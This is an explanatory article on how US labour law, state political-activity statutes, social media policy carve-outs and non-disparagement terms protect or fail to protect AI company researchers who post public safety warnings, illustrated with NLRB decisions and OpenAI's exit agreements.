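In *Miklin Enters., Inc. v. Nat'l Labor Relations Bd* (2017), the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and several other midwestern states, held that workers can lose Section 7 protection, even without a malicious motive, if they disloyally attack their employer's product in a way reasonably calculated to harm the company. Workers at ten Jimmy John's sandwich shops wanted paid sick leave. They put up posters showing two identical sandwiches, one supposedly made by a healthy worker and the other by a sick one. They asked readers whether they could tell the difference and added that the shops' workers had no paid sick days. Their employer,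 MikLin, fired six organisers. The Board ruled for the workers because the posters were about a working condition and the workers had not acted maliciously. But the court found the posters too disloyal to be protected. It also found them misleading, because workers could call in sick.

A Harvard Law Review comment, *MikLin Enterprises, Inc. v. NLRB* (2018), argued that this reasoning defeats the purpose of the Act. Employees appeal to the public because bad publicity gives them leverage, so a rule against harmful publicity protects them only when their appeals are ineffective. The comment also noted that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had read *Jefferson Standard* more narrowly, as a case about employees who hid their labour dispute.

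That is the better reading, but employees could still lose in the D.C. Circuit. In *Endicott Interconnect Technologies v. NLRB* (2006), that court ruled against an employee of an electronics manufacturer who had criticised its management in a newspaper and on an online forum after layoffs. The Board had found that both statements were connected to a labour dispute, but the court held that they were too disparaging to be protected.

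A large AI company might be able to take a California researcher's case to the Eighth Circuit instead of the Ninth, the federal appeals court for California, because the NLRA lets employers seek review in Washington, D.C., or anywhere they do business. Suppose several researchers write that management cut the testing team and that its new model is dangerous as a result. They have linked a working condition to a product, much as the sandwich makers did. Under the Eighth Circuit's approach, they could still lose their protection for claiming that the model is dangerous.

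### Concern for the public and concern for staff

Many AI warnings have a more basic problem. The authors are worried about the public, and Section 7 protects employees' interests as employees.

During a heatwave in July 2002, two employees of a nursing home near Buffalo, New York, called a state hotline for patient care. Several residents had gone to hospital with symptoms of dehydration. Carol Gunnersen, a nurse, dialled the number, and Kathleen Reed, a nursing assistant, pretended to be a resident's relative and talked about the heat, the residents and the lack of water for staff. The home suspended both women and later fired Reed.

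The Board dismissed their case by three votes to two in *Orchard Park Health Care Center, Inc. d/b/a Waters of Orchard Park* (2004). The majority agreed that Reed and Gunnersen had acted together, and commended them for it, but said they had acted for the residents and not to improve their own working conditions. Gunnersen herself had testified that the call "wasn't for working conditions". The majority also held Reed's false identity against her, reasoning that someone complaining about conditions for staff could have said she worked there.

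Ronald Meisburg, a member of the majority, added in a separate opinion that the NLRA "is not a general whistleblowers' statute". He compared patients' wellbeing to a factory's product, which is not a working condition even if workers care about it a great deal. The two dissenters thought that caring for patients was so central to the women's jobs that the Board could not separate it from their working conditions. An AI safety researcher, whose job is to prevent harm to the public, could reasonably make the same argument, but the majority rejected it in this case.

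The majority accepted that a complaint could concern both staff and the public. It distinguished earlier cases in which nurses had complained about their own staffing levels and ambulance workers had complained about inadequate equipment. AI evaluators who protest as a group that they have three days to run three weeks' worth of tests are complaining about their workload, and they should not lose protection merely because they add that rushed tests could endanger users.

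Section 7 protection can depend heavily on what a complaint emphasizes. In the case of the Belchertown drivers, the First Circuit upheld the Board's distinction between drivers who had written mainly about their jobs and those who had written mainly about other concerns, such as children's safety. The second group had no claim under Section 7. Some of the successful drivers had also mentioned child safety, but only in passing.

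Under this distinction, AI company employees who jointly warn that a model could help someone build a biological weapon are probably unprotected, but they are much more likely to have protection if they protest being made to read disturbing model outputs all day without support. Objecting to retaliation is also more likely to be protected. OpenAI researchers who publicly opposed the October 2026 dismissals of Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, and asked for assurances about their own jobs, would probably have a stronger claim than if they repeated a warning about OpenAI's models, because they would be talking about discipline and job security.

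The "Right to Warn" letter also fits Section 7 fairly well. Its signatories wanted to protect the public, but they asked for an end to retaliation and to agreements that restrict what staff can say, and these are terms of employment. Google and OpenAI employees who asked their companies to refuse certain military uses clearly acted together, but they would have had a harder time showing a workplace goal.

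### Recent decisions on political protests

The Board has recently decided two cases about employees who displayed "Black Lives Matter" at work. In 2024 it ruled for a Home Depot employee who had refused to remove the message from an apron. According to the NLRB's *Board Rules Employee's "Black Lives Matter" Action at Home Depot Was Protected*, the employee had followed up on earlier staff complaints about racial discrimination in the same store. The Eighth Circuit set that decision aside in 2025. It assumed that Section 7 covered the display, but held that special circumstances, including safety and Home Depot's public image, justified the ban. Morgan Lewis' *NLRB Holds Whole Foods Lawfully Prohibited Employees from Wearing 'Black Lives Matter'* (2026) explains that the court did not decide whether such messages qualify for protection.

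In *Whole Foods Market, Inc* (2026), the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) held that employees had worn BLM messages without any goal related to their working conditions, so the company could discipline them. According to the NLRB's weekly summary (2026), all three members agreed on this point. The Whole Foods employees had failed to prove a connection between the messages and their working conditions, whereas the Home Depot employee had a documented complaint about the store. Both cases concerned clothing at work, so an employer could not simply apply the Eighth Circuit's ruling to a post from a personal account, but AI employees who post together still need a goal related to their working conditions to be protected.

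A case involving Microsoft is closer to the situation of AI employees. In 2024 the company fired two people for holding a protest on its campus over its cloud computing contracts with the Israeli government. In July 2026, NLRB lawyers advised in *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026) that Section 7 did not cover the protest. The organisers wanted to change whom Microsoft did business with, raise awareness of conditions in Gaza and raise money for humanitarian relief. Their invitation linked to a digital toolkit, which linked to an older petition that included a demand about employees' safety. The lawyers considered this too indirect to show that the protest itself had a workplace goal.

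One of the employees argued that the contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation, then its profits, and eventually its employees' pay. The NLRB lawyers rejected this connection as too remote. They said Section 7 generally doesn't protect attempts to influence a company's overall direction or products, even if the company's finances suffer. An AI researcher who opposes a model launch is usually trying to influence the company's direction or products.

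*Eastex* concerns workers' interests as employees, so the Board would probably want to see a danger connected to the researchers' jobs. Some researchers could point out that AI might kill them too, but they share that risk with everyone else.

The Microsoft memo is not binding, as Decker (2026) points out in *September 4, 2026*, but it indicates how the general counsel is likely to treat similar cases. An employee cannot take a Section 7 claim to the Board without the general counsel's support. McCarter & English's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest* quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying a Board under another administration might reach a different conclusion. Under current Board law, employees can qualify for protection even if improving their working conditions is a secondary goal. The memo acknowledges this rule but says the general counsel wants the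 Board to overturn the decision that states it. It also quotes a court's warning that employees cannot protect an unrelated campaign by "tossing a wage claim in".

A workplace complaint added to a safety warning should therefore be sincere. It also helps if the employees have already raised the problem together and asked for a specific change.

### State laws on politics and life outside work

State laws on political activity suit some AI warnings better because employees don't have to show that they were trying to improve their jobs. These laws vary a lot from state to state.

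Two sections of California's Labor Code protect employees' political activity, and both apply to private employers. Section 1101 bars employers from making or enforcing policies that prevent employees from taking part in politics or that control their political activities. Section 1102 bars employers from using the threat of dismissal to make employees follow or avoid a particular line of political activity. Employees can sue for damages.

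In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone & Telegraph* (1979), the California Supreme Court interpreted these sections broadly, holding that political activity is not limited to parties and elections and includes campaigning for gay rights. The court relied on a definition that covers supporting a candidate or cause and doing something to win other people over. A researcher who asks readers to call their senator about an AI bill easily meets that definition, but one who says only that they are frightened of AI might not.

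The employee must also connect the dismissal to a political policy or threat. This may be difficult if the company had no written rule and fired the employee without warning over a single post, though a lawyer could argue that the dismissal itself showed that a policy existed. The company can also give a non-political reason. In *Couch v. Morgan Stanley* (2016), the Ninth Circuit ruled for a firm that had dismissed a financial adviser after the adviser won a seat on a county board. The firm objected to the demands and conflicts of holding both jobs, not to the adviser's politics. An AI company might claim that it fired a researcher for attacking its product or leaking information, and that the bill was irrelevant.

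Outside politics, California employees have little protection for what they do in their own time. Section 96(k) of the Labor Code lets a state official pursue claims for employees who lose wages because of lawful conduct away from work. But in *Barbee v. Household Automotive Finance Corp.* (2003), the California Court of Appeal held that the section only provides a way to enforce rights employees already have, so it does not create a general right to post without consequences.

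New York's Labor Law section 201-d protects lawful political activities outside working hours, away from the employer's premises and without its equipment, but it defines these activities narrowly as running for public office, campaigning for a candidate, or taking part in fundraising for a candidate, party or political advocacy group. A post supporting an AI bill does not clearly fit this definition, though a fundraiser for a group that supports the bill does. The law also protects recreational activities such as hobbies and reading. An employee could argue that posting is a hobby, but relying on that argument would be risky when the post is a serious warning about the employee's own industry. The law also doesn't protect activities that create a material conflict of interest with the employer's trade secrets, proprietary information or other business interests.

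Connecticut's section 31-51q goes furthest. It lets employees sue a private employer that punishes them for speech that the First Amendment or parts of the state constitution would protect from the government. The speech must be about a matter of public concern, and it loses protection if it substantially or materially interferes with the employee's job performance or working relationship with the employer. The California Court of Appeal mentioned this statute in Joan Grinzi's case.

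Safety researchers often speak about their own work, which at first made it harder for them to get protection under this law. In *Schumann v. Dianon Systems* (2012), Connecticut's Supreme Court held that the First Amendment part of the law does not protect speech made as part of an employee's official duties. In *Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors* (2015), it found wider protection in the state constitution, which can cover even official speech about serious wrongdoing or threats to health and safety. An AI researcher's warning could fit that description well. The employer would probably respond that nobody can keep working with a researcher who has publicly called the company reckless, and a court would have to decide whether the damage to the working relationship was serious enough to defeat the claim.

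Some companies' own policies allow employees to engage in political activity. In February 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told staff that the company would not donate to political action committees, but that employees could "express their ideological beliefs in terms of who they support". Gold reported the memo in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* and noted that OpenAI's president and several of its investors had given more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a group that opposes state-level AI regulation. An OpenAI researcher who backs a state AI bill could therefore be opposing the company's president and some of its investors.

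Lehane's words most naturally apply to supporting candidates. Gold reported that Leading the Future had paid for advertisements against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who favoured AI safeguards and was running for Congress. An employee who campaigned for Bores could have cited the memo. If they worked in New York and campaigned in their own time, they could also have cited section 201-d. The memo is less useful to someone who criticises OpenAI's models. In California, it could still help an employee prove that the company had accepted political activity before a manager decided to punish it.

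### How the three posts fare

The hypothetical researcher manages nobody and is probably an employee under the NLRA. Section 7 is still unlikely to protect Post A, the opinion that companies are developing AI too fast, because the researcher is posting alone about a danger to the public. California's political activity laws are more likely to protect the post, especially if the researcher adds a call to support a particular bill. The disclaimer would help a little by making clear that the researcher is taking part in politics as an individual. New York law would probably not protect the post because the researcher is not campaigning for a candidate or raising money. In Connecticut, the post would have a good chance of protection, since the speed of AI development is a matter of public concern and a general opinion does little to disrupt anyone's work.

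Post B uses public facts to criticise the employer's latest launch. Like the television technicians' handbills, it attacks a product without mentioning a labour dispute. The researcher would have a better claim under Section 7 if colleagues had complained together about rushed testing and the post asked the public to support their request for more time. The researcher would still have to avoid exaggeration, and the Eighth Circuit might rule against them anyway. California's political activity laws would help only if the researcher could show that the company was punishing them for supporting a political cause, not for attacking its product. In Connecticut, the dispute would probably be about whether the post had damaged the working relationship.

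Post C, the unpublished test result, has the weakest protection. In March 2026, Ryan reported in *NLRB Office Clears Netflix In Memo Over Social Media Case* that NLRB attorneys found no protection for a Netflix employee's post linking to a meeting that contained confidential business information. According to Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins*, the employer's interest in confidentiality outweighed the employee's interest in including the link because the employee could have engaged colleagues without it. The AI researcher would first have to show that the post was about working conditions, and then explain why the public needed the actual result.

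State political activity laws are unlikely to protect post C either. The researcher could campaign for a law requiring companies to publish their safety tests, but campaigning would not entitle them to publish this one. If the employer fired them, it could cite the broken confidentiality agreement and say it had no objection to the campaign.

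## How do protected-activity carve-outs in social media policies work?

A company's social media policy may seem to forbid an employee from posting a warning. Many policies contain a carve-out, a clause that exempts certain legally protected acts. Some carve-outs are as short as "except as protected by law", while others list the acts. A carve-out usually gives employees no new rights, so it doesn't protect a warning that the law leaves unprotected. But employees may learn from it about rights they would otherwise be afraid to use, and an employer may need a carve-out to keep the rest of its policy legal.

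### Why a rule can be illegal before anyone breaks it

SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, says that a rule against negative comments about the company could discourage employees from discussing pay or working conditions. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) protects employees who act together over such matters, but those who fear for their jobs may keep quiet because of the rule. The company then has no reason to punish anyone, and nobody has a dismissal to challenge.

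The National Labor Relations Board lets employees challenge the wording of an employer's rule. In *Stericycle, Inc. and Teamsters Local 628* (2023), the Board explained that it would otherwise have to wait until a rule had silenced people and then try to undo the damage.

A successful challenge usually forces the employer to withdraw or rewrite the rule, and it can also help an employee who has already lost their job. Under *Continental Group* (2011), the Board generally treats discipline under an illegally broad rule as illegal too, if the employee broke the rule by doing something Section 7 protects or something closely related. This might help a researcher who complained online about their team's workload without consulting colleagues, but probably not one who warned that a model could help terrorists, because that warning has little to do with working conditions.

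### From Lutheran Heritage to Stericycle

The Board has changed its test for work rules twice since 2004. Under the test it applied that year in *Lutheran Heritage Village-Livonia*, a rule was illegal if it explicitly restricted activity protected by Section 7. A rule with no explicit restriction was still illegal if employees would reasonably read it as restricting protected activity, if the employer had adopted it in response to union activity, or if the employer had used it against protected activity. The Board did not make clear how much weight to give the employer's reasons for having the rule.

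In *Boeing* (2017), a case about a ban on cameras at the aircraft maker's sites, the Board gave more weight to employers' reasons for their rules. *NLRB General Counsel Issues Memorandum Asking Board to Overturn Biden-Era Precedent* (Baisden, Primm and Veneman, 2026) explains that the Board compared a rule's likely effect on Section 7 rights with the employer's justification and did not presume that either side should win. The Board also sorted rules into three categories, and rules in one of them were always lawful. By 2020 it had put rules against disparaging the employer in that category, so companies could keep them almost regardless of their wording.

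*Stericycle* abolished the categories. If a rule doesn't mention protected activity and the employer did not adopt it in response to such activity, the Board now proceeds as follows:

1. The Board's general counsel must show that the rule has a reasonable tendency to discourage employees from using their Section 7 rights. The Board reads the rule as if it were an employee who depends on the job and is thinking of doing something protected. If that employee could reasonably read the rule as a threat, this is enough, even if a harmless reading is also reasonable. The employer's intentions don't matter.
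2. If the general counsel succeeds, the Board presumes that the rule is unlawful.
3. The employer can rebut the presumption by proving that the rule advances a legitimate and substantial business interest and that a narrower rule would not do the job.
4. An employer that proves both points may keep the rule.

An AI company might forbid staff to discuss "the company's models or practices" online without approval. A researcher could reasonably take "practices" to include long hours or understaffing. The company has a substantial interest in keeping its model designs secret, but it would probably lose at the third step because it could protect those designs with a narrower ban on disclosing unpublished technical information.

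Employers sometimes win. In January 2026, an NLRB judge dismissed a complaint about a workplace recording policy because the general counsel had not proved the first step, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Workplace Recording Policy Gets Thumbs Up From NLRB Judge* (2026).

### Stericycle in December 2026

*Stericycle* still appears to be the law, but the agency's general counsel, Crystal Carey, is less willing to enforce it and wants the Board to overturn it.

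In *Case Handling Guidance*, Carey (2026) told regional offices in February to seek settlements when an employee objected only to a rule's existence. If the employer agrees to change the rule, the office should ask the employee to withdraw the charge, and may dismiss it if the employee refuses. Carey wanted offices to concentrate on obvious violations, such as a ban on discussing wages, and not to pursue a rule merely because it was vague. This is hard to reconcile with *Stericycle*, in which the Board worried about vague rules because nervous employees read them broadly. The memo did not change the legal test, as Proskauer's *No Harm, No Foul* (2026) points out. But the general counsel has unreviewable discretion not to prosecute, so an employee with a good argument under *Stericycle* may never get a ruling on it.

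In August, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (Carey, 2026) confirmed that the general counsel's office was asking the Board to overturn *Stericycle* in a case against Honeywell International. Regional offices were to keep applying existing law in the meantime. The Board's three Republicans now have enough votes to overturn *Stericycle*.

The new majority's first reversal, on 23 September, instead concerned employees who behave abusively during protected activity. In *Lion Elastomers*, the Board returned to an older test of whether the employer punished the employee for the protected activity or would have imposed the same discipline for the abuse anyway. Employees who insult a manager in a post about working conditions are therefore less protected than before. Bass, Berry & Sims' *NLRB Restores Employer-Friendly Discipline Standard For Worker Outbursts* (2026), dated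 1 December, describes this as the majority's first change to precedent and predicts more.

Baisden and colleagues presume that Carey wants to return to *Boeing*. Companies could then defend broad social media policies more easily, though not all of them. In March 2025, a judge found a social media rule at the Virginia company Bookholders presumptively unlawful under *Stericycle* and noted that it would also have failed under *Boeing*, according to a review in *Japan October 2025 Bundle* (2025).

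### Do carve-outs rescue a broad rule?

A generic carve-out, such as "except as protected by law", does little for employees who don't know what the law protects. In *Ingram Book Company* (1994), the company promised in its handbook to follow state or federal law if a policy conflicted with it. The Board rejected this carve-out, observing that ordinary employees "do not generally carry lawbooks to work". A researcher who reads "do not criticise the company, except as protected by law" still has to work out whether Section 7 covers the criticism, which even judges find difficult.

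A carve-out is more likely to work if it names the protected acts. In *First Transit* (2014), the Board accepted that an express notice of employees' rights could sometimes clarify an otherwise unlawful rule. But the bus company's notice was a separate policy, mainly about joining or not joining a union, and the Board held that this did not cover the many other activities Section 7 protects. The company also had not placed the notice near the rules it was supposed to clarify, or referred to it in them.

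After *Stericycle*, Kelly Robreno Koster, a lawyer interviewed by HR Dive, suggested a much broader statement that nothing in the policy restricts employees' rights under the NLRA, including the rights to organise, join a union, bargain collectively and engage in other concerted activities for mutual aid or protection. Koster cautioned that nobody yet knew whether it would work. Marvin Kaplan, who dissented in *Stericycle*, thought a carve-out seemed to be the only way for employers to win under the new test, but that its legal effect would stay unclear until the Board ruled on one. Fisher Phillips' *Employers Still Need to Follow NLRB’s Strict Handbook Rules* warns that carve-outs will not cure vague or overbroad language.

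Koster's wording is more specific than "except as protected by law", but it mostly repeats the statute. Few AI researchers would guess that "mutual aid or protection" can include telling a reporter that their team has too little time for testing. A more useful carve-out would say, next to the rule on press contact, that employees may discuss pay, hours, staffing and discipline with each other, journalists and the public. This would also make it harder for a company to argue later that it had meant to forbid such discussions.

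Even a perfectly drafted carve-out would not protect post A (the hypothetical researcher's opinion that companies are developing AI too fast) if Section 7 doesn't cover that post.

### Can an employer require a disclaimer on every post?

The law is unsettled on whether employers can require disclaimers on employees' personal speech. The supermarket company Kroger required employees to add a disclaimer almost identical to IBM's 2005 model if they identified themselves as Kroger staff and published any work-related information online.

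In 2014 an administrative law judge, who hears cases before they reach the Board, found Kroger's disclaimer rule illegal. The judge accepted that Kroger had a legitimate interest in preventing confusion about who spoke for it, but thought the rule was broad enough to discourage employees from discussing how to improve their working conditions. Yager, an adviser at the employers' group HR Policy Association, complained that Kroger had not used the rule to stop any protected discussion and that the judge had not explained how to write a legal rule. Mondaq's *Employers Beware* recounts that the ruling also surprised employers because the general counsel's office had previously recommended a similar disclaimer and called requiring it "not unlawful".

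The general counsel's lawyers took a more favourable view of disclaimers in 2018, when reviewing the pharmacy chain CVS Health's social media rules under *Boeing*. They approved most of the rules, including one providing a disclaimer for personal opinions, according to Shawe Rosenthal's *NLRB Issues Advice Memo on Social Media Rules*. But Sophir (2018), in *CVS Health*, concluded that the company could not make employees give their real names when they discussed CVS or their work online. Employees who want to organise may have good reason to stay anonymous. According to Vorys (2019), the lawyers thought CVS could avoid confusion by having employees state that they weren't speaking for the company.

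Neither source settles the matter, because the Board is not bound by its general counsel's advice or by a judge's ruling that it has not adopted, and both predate *Stericycle*. Under the current test, a company would struggle to justify requiring a disclaimer on every post, since nobody will mistake personal posts such as holiday photographs for company statements. Kroger's rule was narrower and still failed. A company would have a stronger case if it required the disclaimer only where readers might reasonably think the author was speaking for the company.

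Testing this point is rarely worthwhile for an employee, because leaving out the disclaimer gives the company a simple reason for discipline unrelated to the safety warning.

### The Netflix memo

The NLRB's Division of Advice, the part of the general counsel's office that advises regional offices on difficult cases, found the Netflix employee's post unprotected. NLRB's *Netflix, Inc., 32-CA-315576 (Case Closing Email)* (2026) sets out facts that were fairly favorable to the employee.

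Netflix held a meeting for a few hundred employees in 2022. Managers mostly presented confidential business information, but at the end they answered an employee's question about demotions, attrition and pay. The employee then posted on Blind, a website where verified staff discuss their companies anonymously. The post explained why the employee had asked the question, linked to a recording of the meeting and said where to find the answer. Only people with a current Netflix login could open the link. When Netflix asked the employee to remove it, the employee did so and apologised. The company indicated that it planned no further action, but fired the employee the next day.

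The lawyers noted that the employee could have discussed pay without the link, and stressed that the meeting had covered sensitive business information. They also used the apology as evidence that the employee had knowingly broken the rules. They told the regional office, which had already issued a complaint against Netflix, to drop the case.

The lawyers then approved the policy itself under *Stericycle*. Netflix told staff to keep confidential "anything you learn, invent, write, develop or create" at work, which could include their own salaries. But its examples included product technology, customer data and business plans, and the lawyers thought these showed that the rule covered only business information. They similarly read a ban on answering journalists' questions about Netflix as applying only to discussing business matters on the company's behalf.

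Barnes & Thornburg (2026) considers this reading more lenient than those in earlier Board decisions, and the point about journalists is especially debatable. An employee who depends on the job could reasonably take an instruction not to answer questions about Netflix literally. Under *Stericycle*, one such reading is enough to create the presumption against the employer.

The memo does not bind the Board, but its warning about links matters for AI employees. Researchers who post together about rushed testing could describe their workload without linking to the internal evaluation that shows what the tests missed. If they link to it, the company can argue about confidentiality and may not have to defend the workload.

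### Carve-outs from other laws

Employment and confidentiality agreements often also contain carve-outs based on other laws. Section 7 and the three laws below cover different information, and only some let employees share it with the public.

| Law | Information covered | Permitted recipients | Can it cover a public post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 7 of the NLRA | Working conditions, when employees act together | Colleagues, authorities, the press and the public | Yes |
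| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Possible violations of securities law | Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission | No |
| 18 USC 1833(b) | Trade secrets that help report a suspected violation of law | Officials and lawyers in confidence, or a court under seal | No |
| California Government Code 12964.5 | Unlawful acts in the workplace | Not limited | Yes |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, adopted Rule 21F-17 in 2011. The rule prohibits anyone from impeding a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. As with work rules, the wording can be illegal by itself. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had told witnesses in internal investigations that they could be fired for discussing the investigations without its lawyers'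 approval, although the SEC knew of nobody who had stayed silent as a result. In 2023 the SEC also penalised a privately held company, Monolith Resources, so AI developers aren't exempt just because they are privately held.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. They alleged that the company had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. They also said its non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process. The SEC appears to have taken no public action against OpenAI since then.

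Rule 21F-17 would help a researcher who told the SEC that a company had misled investors about its safety tests. It would not help if the researcher told the SEC only that a model was dangerous, or told the public about either problem.

Congress created the trade secret immunity in 18 USC 1833(b) in 2016. A person is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in agreements about confidential information, or refer to a policy that does. An employer that doesn't give an employee this notice can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from them under the federal trade secrets statute.

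This immunity would not cover post C, the unpublished result suggesting that a model poses a catastrophic risk. The researcher could give the same result to the California Attorney General in confidence to report a suspected breach of SB 53, the state's AI safety law. But if the danger involved no breach of law, the immunity would not apply even to a confidential report. The immunity also protects only against liability under trade secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of contract.

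California's section 12964.5 is more useful for public speech because the statement it requires doesn't limit the audience to an authority. Non-disparagement terms and other contract terms that restrict what employees say about workplace conditions must state, in substantially the form the law provides, that nothing prevents employees from "discussing or disclosing information about unlawful acts in the workplace". The required wording gives harassment and discrimination as examples, and adds any other conduct the employee has reason to believe is unlawful.

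A researcher could argue that "any other conduct" includes a breach of SB 53. The company might reply that the law is about mistreatment of staff, and that releasing a dangerous model is not an act "in the workplace". The section also lets employers protect trade secrets and confidential information that do not involve unlawful acts in the workplace, so it gives little protection to a researcher who discloses a test result that is alarming but not evidence of anything illegal.

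### OpenAI's policy, clause by clause

A carve-out can broadly protect employees' communication with authorities but barely address their communication with the public. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* of January 2026 is an example, although it is not a social media policy.

The definitions are broad. Safety concerns include inadequate safeguards, gaps in the launch process and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for managing severe risks. To act in good faith, employees need only a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. They lose protection if they know their report is false or misleading.

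OpenAI also defines retaliation broadly enough to include isolating people or reducing their responsibilities. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Managers need to be able to criticise poor work, but an employee who gets a bad review after raising a concern may have trouble showing that the exception doesn't apply.

The main carve-out is the external reporting clause, which lets staff go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. The clause names the SEC as one of these authorities, which addresses the 2024 allegation about prior consent. OpenAI also promises not to retaliate against staff who use the clause in good faith. The clause goes further than the trade secret immunity because it refers to "concerns" and not just violations of law, so an employee could argue that it covers a report about a lawful but dangerous product.

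The clause does not cover journalists, and the ban on media leaks has no carve-out of its own. A nearby ban on taking documents outside OpenAI's systems has a generic exception, "unless protected by law", but the ban on leaks lacks even that. The policy does not say that employees may speak to the press about their working conditions, although Section 7 sometimes protects this. Lawyers who followed the reasoning in the Netflix memo would probably conclude that the heading "Confidential Information" limits the ban to business secrets, but an anxious employee might not.

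OpenAI's announcement bans current and former employees from revealing trade secrets. It makes an exception for protected disclosures, but readers still have to find out which disclosures the law protects.

According to the European Union appendix, the law may protect public disclosure if an earlier report did not lead to appropriate action in time, if the employee reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if they reasonably believe that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or the loss of evidence. The appendix warns that other public disclosures may not be protected. It reflects EU law and does not give a researcher in San Francisco the right to publish the same information.

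The policy also sets a less definite timetable for safety concerns than for misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally provides an update within 30 days. Compliance promises to say when its review of a safety concern has ended, but gives no deadline. That could matter to an employee who has raised a problem shortly before a launch and is deciding whether to contact an authority.

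### What other AI companies have published

A proper comparison is difficult because AIWI found that no other major AI company had published its full internal reporting policy by January 2026. In its public code of conduct, Google promises not to retaliate against people who report possible violations of the code, its policies or the law. This is narrower than OpenAI's promise, because a researcher worried about a lawful product that complies with Google's policies has no violation to report. Google may offer more protection in unpublished policies.

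Anthropic has published a promise that comes closer to covering a public post. In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities, it said it would not impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. It also promised not to stop them from revealing that such a clause existed. An Anthropic employee could cite this in defence of post B, which criticises the employer's latest launch using public facts. The promise does not cover confidentiality, so it would not allow the employee to publish the test result in post C.

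## What do non-disparagement terms forbid, and when do they bind?

Employees who criticise their company using only public facts do not breach a confidentiality agreement, but they may breach a non-disparagement term, which usually makes no exception for true statements. Companies put these terms in employment contracts, confidentiality agreements and the exit agreements they offer to departing employees.

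### Defamation, confidentiality and disparagement

A company that sues for defamation in the United States must show that someone made a false statement of fact that damaged its reputation, so true statements and pure opinions are not defamatory. To enforce a confidentiality agreement, the company must show that the information was not public. Under a non-disparagement term, the main question is whether the statement makes the company look bad.

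| Statement about the company | Defamation? | Breach of confidentiality? | Breach of a broad non-disparagement term? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A damaging factual claim that is false | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| A true but alarming unpublished test result | No | Yes | Probably |
| Harsh criticism based on public facts | No | No | Yes |

A personal-speech disclaimer doesn't exempt an employee from a non-disparagement term, because the employee made the promise as an individual. The company already controls its official statements, so the term mainly restricts what people say for themselves. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left Google DeepMind in October 2026, wrote in her resignation letter that she was speaking personally and that nothing in it represented Google's views, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026).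 Her contract restricted her own criticism of Google, and the disclaimer confirmed that the criticism was hers.

### The parts of a term

The non-disparagement term in OpenAI's exit agreement covered disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 online post that quotes the document. A former employee could argue that a safety warning is calculated to protect the public, not to harm OpenAI. The company could reply that anyone who publishes such a warning knows it will harm the company's reputation.

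Readers disagree about how much these terms forbid. The post read a neighbouring clause, on interfering with OpenAI's relationships with staff, suppliers and investors, as banning anything that might hurt the company financially. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, thought the clause only stopped people from stealing business relationships. The writers added his objection to the post and said they were not confident it was wrong.

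A non-disparagement term that ends after a year delays a warning, while a lifetime term prevents it. Some agreements also forbid the employee from revealing that the term exists. Outsiders may then assume that an employee who stays silent has no complaints.

The last two parts are what the employee gets for signing and what happens after a breach. In an ordinary severance agreement, the company offers extra money, often some weeks or months of pay, which an employee can turn down to stay free to speak. If a signatory breaks the promise, the company may claim damages, ask for an order to stop, or demand a fixed sum for each breach. OpenAI's agreement made signatories liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit.

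### OpenAI's exit agreements

Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed OpenAI's exit terms in May 2024. The terms barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to excerpts in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

OpenAI's terms were unusual because employees who refused them could lose all their equity, even vested equity, which they had already earned. The company had told staff when they joined that they would have to sign a "general release" on leaving or give up that equity. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, but departing employees found that OpenAI's also included the ban on criticism.

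In two cases that Piper reviewed, departing employees had seven days to sign before the offer expired. After one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped saying that it could cancel the person's equity and said instead that it could prevent them from selling it. OpenAI was a private company whose staff could sell equity only at occasional events, so equity they could never sell would have been worth little to them.

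Some lawyers doubted that the agreements were enforceable. A contract generally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI seemed to give people nothing by letting them keep what they already owned. Most people also wouldn't expect a general release to contain a lifetime ban on criticism. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He had left OpenAI after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. In an online discussion about compensating him, started by a user called simeon_c, Kokotajlo said that he did not yet know what criticism he wanted to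 make, was a bit scared of media attention and was unsure whether the sacrifice had been worth it. Most people would find it hard to give up that much money for the right to make criticisms they had not yet thought of, which helps explain why so many signed.

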